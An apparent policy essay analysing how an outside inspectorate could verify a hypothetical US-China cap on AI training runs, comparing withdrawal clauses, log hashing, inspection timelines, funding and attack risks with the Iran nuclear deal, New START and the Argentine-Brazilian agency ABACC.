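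In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026), the head of Anthropic, proposed legislation that would require outside testing and place evaluators inside AI companies. The government could block risky training, and companies would have to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. Anthropic already imposes a 14-day wait on itself, according to Parekh (2026), in *AI*. Evaluators working under American law could check American companies, but China would have little reason to trust their findings, and they would have no right to enter Chinese data centres.

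## How an AI agreement with an outside verifier would face the same tests

By late 2026 the United States and China had begun to agree on small things about AI. In September they promised a channel for handling AI-related incidents, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*. In November the US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said the two presidents had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). Udinmwen (2026) pointed out in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that neither side had explained how that would work.

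Suppose the two governments go much further. They ban training runs above 10²⁶ operations, a hundred times the limit in the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues, and adopt that draft's limit of 10²³ operations for retraining older models. They ask an outside agency, here called the inspectorate, to verify both limits for ten years. Its staff come from many countries and answer to a board of member states, much as at the IAEA. Inspectors count the chips in declared data centres, check logs of how the chips have been used, and can ask to enter undeclared buildings.

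### If one side leaves

The United States left the Iran deal while inspectors were still reporting that Iran was keeping to the main limits. In the hypothetical AI agreement, a new American president might likewise decide in year three that the cap wastes the country's lead, even though the inspectorate has found no violation in China.

Negotiators could require countries to give notice before withdrawing. Scher and colleagues propose twelve months, during which the departing country would hand its large chip clusters over to outside control or disable them. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, recommends four months, about as long as the fastest large data centre so far took to build. In Finke's scenario, a country outside the agreement suddenly acquires enough chips for a training run at the limit and starts to build a data centre. A member that had to give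 longer notice might lose its lead while still bound by the limit.

Twelve months would give the remaining country more time to react, but the departing country would have to disable chips during that year, and it is unlikely to do so if it is leaving to train a bigger model. Finke assumes that great powers would face few material penalties and would comply mainly to protect their reputations.

A more modest clause could draw on the example of Iran, which kept the extra monitoring for almost three years after the American withdrawal. Under it, either country could drop the cap after four months' notice, but both would have to admit inspectors for another two years. The country that wanted to stay could see what its rival was training and would not have to assume the worst. The clause would probably fail once a government had something to hide or noticed, as Iran did, that it could use access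 to bargain.

Scher and colleagues also mention switches that would let each country permanently shut off the other's clusters. These would do far more to deter a country from leaving than any wording in the agreement could. But each government would have to install in its own data centres a device that its main rival could use against it, and that a hacker might find.

### What would still apply afterwards

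When Iran ended the extra monitoring in 2021, its safeguards agreement still let inspectors measure the uranium at Natanz. AI has no equivalent treaty, so if the cap collapsed, the inspectors would have no right to stay.

The governments could therefore sign two agreements. One would set the cap and could expire. The other would have no end date and would require each country to keep a register of its large chip clusters and let inspectors count the chips in them several times a year. Counting chips reveals less than reading their logs, so a government might keep accepting the counts after the first agreement had ended. If the two countries later restored the cap, inspectors would have an unbroken count to start from, which the IAEA lacked for Iran's centrifuges.

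A treaty would take time. Belfield notes that the IAEA's model inspection agreement came only in the early 1970s, thirteen years after the agency's founding. An American president would also need two thirds of the Senate to approve the treaty. Negotiators in a hurry would be tempted to start with the cap and leave the treaty for later. The six powers did this with Iran's ratification of the Additional Protocol, and Iran never ratified it. Even a treaty in force does not guarantee access, since Iran has kept inspectors out of its bombed plants despite its safeguards agreement.

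### Who keeps the records

From February 2021 the IAEA's cameras kept running, but the recordings stayed in Iran and inspectors could not watch them. Under an AI agreement, this would probably be the normal arrangement from the first day, because a training log may expose a company's code and data. Scher and colleagues' draft forbids inspectors from taking storage devices or data out of the building.

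A partial remedy is a hash, a short string of characters that software computes from a file. Changing even one character of the file produces a completely different string. A monitoring computer at the data centre would hash its log every hour and send only the string to the inspectorate. On their next visit, inspectors would recompute the string from the stored log to check that nobody had edited it. If the strings stopped arriving, the inspectorate would know within the hour, and the agreement could require it to tell both governments immediately.

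Hashes can show that a log is unchanged, but not that it was accurate to begin with. If an operator fed false readings to the monitoring computer, the hashes would still be valid. And if the government refused to open the log store, the inspectorate would have thousands of hashes and no logs to compare them with. It would still have had an early warning, which Iran's sealed recordings could not provide.

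### The dispute clock and the speed of a violation

Under the Iran deal, a dispute over access to a suspicious site could last 24 days from the IAEA's written request. Whether that would be quick enough for an AI agreement depends on the violation.

Training a model with 10²⁶ operations would take about 56 million chip-hours on H100s running at half their maximum speed, which is 94 days on 25,000 chips or 23 days on 100,000. Copying the finished model is far quicker. A model with a trillion weights, stored at two bytes each, is a two-terabyte file. A connection of one gigabit a second can transfer it in about four and a half hours, and one of 25 gigabits a second in 11 minutes.

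| Violation | Time the violator needs | What access within 24 days could achieve |
|---|---|---|
| Building a large secret data centre | Four months at the fastest so far | Inspectors could find it before it opened |
| A banned training run on 25,000 chips | 94 days | Inspectors could catch it in progress if they asked by day 70 |
| The same run on 100,000 chips | 23 days | Inspectors would arrive after it had finished |
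| Retraining an older model up to the limit of 10²³ operations, on 1,000 chips | 56 hours | The same |
| Copying a finished model | Minutes to hours | The same, and the original would look untouched |

The 24-day procedure therefore suits construction and slow training runs. Baker and colleagues limit their study of verification to a similar category, work that uses thousands of chips for several months. Punishment would take longer, since restoring sanctions on Iran after a refused inspection could take 89 days. On that timetable, inspectors would have to request access by day 5 of the 94-day run for sanctions to take effect before the model was finished.

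Late access would also be less useful than it was in Iran. Uranium particles survived at Varamin through demolition and sixteen years of weather, but an operator can wipe a disk in an afternoon. Inspectors who arrived after 24 days might establish from electricity bills and serial numbers that a building had held 100,000 chips in use, but they would have much more trouble finding out what the chips had computed.

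The draft treaty has a faster procedure. A country has five days to answer a concern and 24 hours to open a suspected site, and officials may search people and vehicles leaving the site during those 24 hours. But the United States or China could veto an inspection of its own site. In the hypothetical, the two governments could reverse the voting rule, as the drafters of snapback did, so that every inspection would go ahead unless the board voted to stop it. Under a similar rule in the Chemical Weapons Convention, a challenge inspection goes ahead unless three quarters of the executive council's members vote to stop it within 12 hours. But no member country requested one in the convention's first 25 years, perhaps because each feared a request in return.

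No inspection procedure is fast enough to keep up with copying, so an agreement would have to slow copying down. Scher and Thiergart propose a secured data centre. If inspectors limited its outgoing connection to 10 megabits a second, sending out the two-terabyte file would take 18 and a half days. The same connection could carry about 200,000 words of text a second, enough to answer a few thousand users at once but far too little for a popular commercial service. Guards would still have to search for portable drives.

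### When compliance itself shortens the warning

The Iran deal was meant to hold breakout time steady for ten years by limiting both centrifuges and uranium. An AI agreement that only capped training runs would not hold anything comparable steady.

In *Agreements Have a Clock*, Gan (2026) models a pause between a leading country and a follower six months behind. At the start, a follower that secretly resumed development would need 12 months to reach the paused leader. Both countries keep adding chips during the pause, and Gan assumes their computing power doubles every six months, so after two years the follower would need only 5.74 months, even though neither side had broken a rule. As this warning time shrinks, the monitoring needed to deter cheating becomes more expensive. Once it falls to 6.89 months, the monitoring costs more than the agreement is worth to at least one of the countries.

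| Assumption in Gan's example | How long both countries have reason to cooperate |
|---|---|
| Baseline | 18.9 months |
| Both also carry out matched, verified safety research | 25.5 months |
| Monitoring costs half as much | 31.8 months |
| Monitoring costs twice as much | Not even at the start |

The pause Gan wants to test, which the AI Futures Project proposed in a plan, would last five years. Warning times would also be shorter between more equal rivals. If the follower had as much computing power as the leader, it would catch up in 4.4 months, and deterring it would take about 2.7 times as much monitoring.

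The exact months mean little, because Gan assumes what each country stands to gain or lose and bases the calibration on a scenario. The direction is more believable, since more chips mean a faster breakout, as more centrifuges did. An agreement that lets the number of chips grow will therefore need inspections to become more frequent each year. The two governments could also limit the number of chips, but that would cost them much more than storing centrifuges cost Iran, because the chips that could train a banned model also serve paying customers.

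### Money, inspectors and secrets

In November 2025, IAEA members owed the agency about €135 million. An AI inspectorate could be even more exposed to missed payments. Under Scher and colleagues' draft, the United States and China would at first pay the whole regular budget. If they split it equally, either government could cut the inspectorate's income in half by withholding payment over a report it disliked.

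They could pay two years in advance into an account that neither controls, or charge a levy on chips. At the 2025 price of an H100, a 1% levy would raise roughly $310 a chip, or $310 million on a million chips. That would cover the $160 million in wages for four resident inspectors at each of 200 data centres, at $200,000 a person. But governments would have to collect the levy and could stop doing so. The inspectorate would also have a conflict of interest, because it is supposed to limit the use of chips but would earn more when companies sold more of them.

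The nationality of inspectors would also cause disputes. Iran accepted no American inspectors, and in 2023 it barred several of the IAEA's most experienced specialists. Many of the people who understand the largest training runs have worked for American or Chinese companies, so each government would have grounds to suspect the other's best candidates. The draft requires both the inspected country and the country that asked for the inspection to approve the team, so either could delay it. A better clause might let a country reject at most a tenth of the inspectors each year and require it to accept equally qualified replacements within 30 days, though a government could still hold up their visas.

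Companies would also resist. Belfield recalls that in the 1990s the American pharmaceutical industry lobbied against inspections under the Biological Weapons Convention because it feared losing trade secrets. He thinks worries about Chinese espionage make it more likely that an inspectorate would consist of American allies and exclude China. Such a body could not verify an agreement between the United States and China.

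Nuclear inspectors have sometimes worked around this problem. In 2004 Brazil put screens around the centrifuges at its Resende plant to protect their design, and after months of argument the IAEA accepted a partial view. Inspectors could still measure the uranium going in and coming out. With a similar screen around AI chips, inspectors could count the chips but not learn what they were being used to train. An inspector who saw a valuable training method could also remember it and use it elsewhere, which is harder to do with a centrifuge design.

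### An attack on a data centre

Israel and the United States bombed Iran's enrichment plants while the IAEA was still inspecting them, and the agency has been unable to account for the uranium since. An AI agreement might make such attacks more likely. Scher and colleagues' draft explicitly allows "Protective Actions", including sabotage by hackers and military strikes on AI hardware, as a last resort against anyone trying to build superintelligence. It cites the 2025 strikes on Iran as a precedent.

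The argument for an open threat is that it deters cheating and that written conditions limit its abuse. But the inspectorate's register would list the location of every large cluster in both countries. Iran refused to reveal where its uranium was partly because it feared another attack, and a Chinese or American general could object to the register for the same reason.

The hypothetical agreement could forbid attacks on any declared site that admits inspectors. It could also require the owner of a damaged site to report within two weeks on what had survived, a deadline the 2025 Cairo arrangement with Iran did not have. The ban on attacks would give both countries a reason to declare their data centres, but it would not restrain a government that believed its rival was days from a decisive breakthrough, or bind countries outside the agreement.

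Missing chips would be less alarming than missing uranium. Suppose inspectors could not find 5,000 of the 100,000 chips at a bombed site. Those 5,000 would need about 15 months to complete a training run of 10²⁶ operations, whereas the 60% enriched uranium Iran had in June 2025 needed only days of further enrichment for use in a bomb. But nobody could rule out that the owner had copied a finished model elsewhere before the attack.

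### Two powers instead of one inspected state

Iran was much weaker than the powers it negotiated with, and only Iran accepted inspections of its nuclear programme under the deal. In the hypothetical AI agreement, the two strongest AI powers would both be inspected, and they would also be the inspectorate's most important members.

In an AI agreement between the United States and China, each side's main benefit would be the other's restraint, and the same inspectors would check both. This would remove one of the Iran deal's weaknesses, the lack of any outside check on sanctions relief. But the Iran deal's main penalty, the snapback of UN sanctions, would not be available, because both countries have Security Council vetoes and neither is under old UN sanctions that could be restored. Other countries could threaten to restrict trade, but few could afford to for long.

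The United States could offer to relax its restrictions on selling advanced chips to China in exchange for inspections. Baker and colleagues suggest that reliable checks on how buyers use exported chips could let American companies sell more of them. But China would keep the chips it had bought if the deal collapsed, whereas Iran lost its sanctions relief within months of the American withdrawal. American negotiators would therefore want to release the chips slowly, and Chinese negotiators would remember how easily the United States had reversed its promises to Iran.

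### New START and its expiry

Under the New START treaty, in force from February 2011, the United States and Russia sent their own inspectors to check each other and drew their own conclusions, without an outside agency. The treaty limited each country to 1,550 deployed strategic nuclear warheads. The US Bureau of Arms Control, Verification and Compliance's *New START Treaty Implementation Update* (2012) explains that each side could make 18 inspections a year, ten at bases with deployed weapons and eight at places that held only non-deployed ones.

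The treaty lasted fifteen years, but inspections took place for only nine of them. The pandemic stopped them in March 2020, and the dispute over Ukraine kept them from resuming. Russia suspended its participation in February 2023 but said it would still respect the limits. The United States responded to the suspension by withholding its own data.

New START expired in February 2026. *(Just Like) New START is Over* (Lewis and Stein, 2026) mentioned reports of an informal understanding to do nothing drastic for six months. In August, Kommersant's *Как американское «лучшее» стало врагом хорошего* (2026) reported that Moscow had offered to keep the treaty's limits, that Washington wanted a better agreement that included China, and that the two sides were not talking. In late September, the Kremlin's spokesman said talks should have started "yesterday" (DeCamp, 2026, *Kremlin Says US-Russia Arms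 Control Talks Should Have Started ‘Yesterday’*).

### The Argentine-Brazilian agency

Argentina and Brazil combined the two methods in 1991, when both had enrichment programmes and neither had joined the NPT. They created a joint agency, ABACC, which sends each country's inspectors to the other's plants. Under a separate agreement with both countries and ABACC, the IAEA also inspects the plants and reaches its own conclusions.

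Each country therefore has its own experts inside the other's plants, and the rest of the world does not have to take the two neighbours' word. The arrangement has lasted more than thirty years, but it began under easy conditions. Both countries had recently returned to civilian rule, their presidents had already visited each other's nuclear sites, and neither had a bomb to give up. The United States and China have no similar advantages in AI.

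### Whether an outside body would last longer

The Iran deal is good evidence for using an outside verifier. American inspectors would presumably have left when the United States quit the deal in May 2018. IAEA inspectors stayed, and the deal's extra monitoring continued until February 2021. When Russia stopped admitting American inspectors under New START, there were no neutral inspectors to continue the work. An outside agency can also keep its records, equipment and trained staff while relations between two governments are poor, and either government can readmit it without appearing to give in to the other.

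Iran had no inspectors in the United States, so it could expel the IAEA's without losing any of its own. Under a reciprocal treaty, a government that shuts out foreign inspectors expects to lose its own inspections of the other side. That expectation did not save New START, but Russia and the United States could also count each other's missile silos by satellite. Satellites can show data centres but not what the chips inside are computing, so each country would have more to lose by ending inspections under an AI treaty. Great powers also trust their own analysts more than an outside agency's. They have never let an outside agency verify limits on their nuclear arsenals, and Scher and colleagues expect the same reluctance over AI.

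An outside body is probably more likely to survive if one government walks away or the two governments fall out over something unrelated, such as Taiwan. A reciprocal system seems better at discouraging a government from gradually restricting inspections, because the other side can immediately do the same. For the hypothetical agreement, a version of the Argentine-Brazilian model therefore looks better than either system alone. American and Chinese inspectors would visit each other's data centres in teams led by the inspectorate, which would keep its own copy of the chip register and the hashes. If the two countries expelled each other's nationals, the inspectorate's other staff would have the right to stay.

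Either government could still expel all the verifier's staff on the same day. Each would then have to guess what the other was training. They would have perhaps a few months of warning, and less each year as they added chips.
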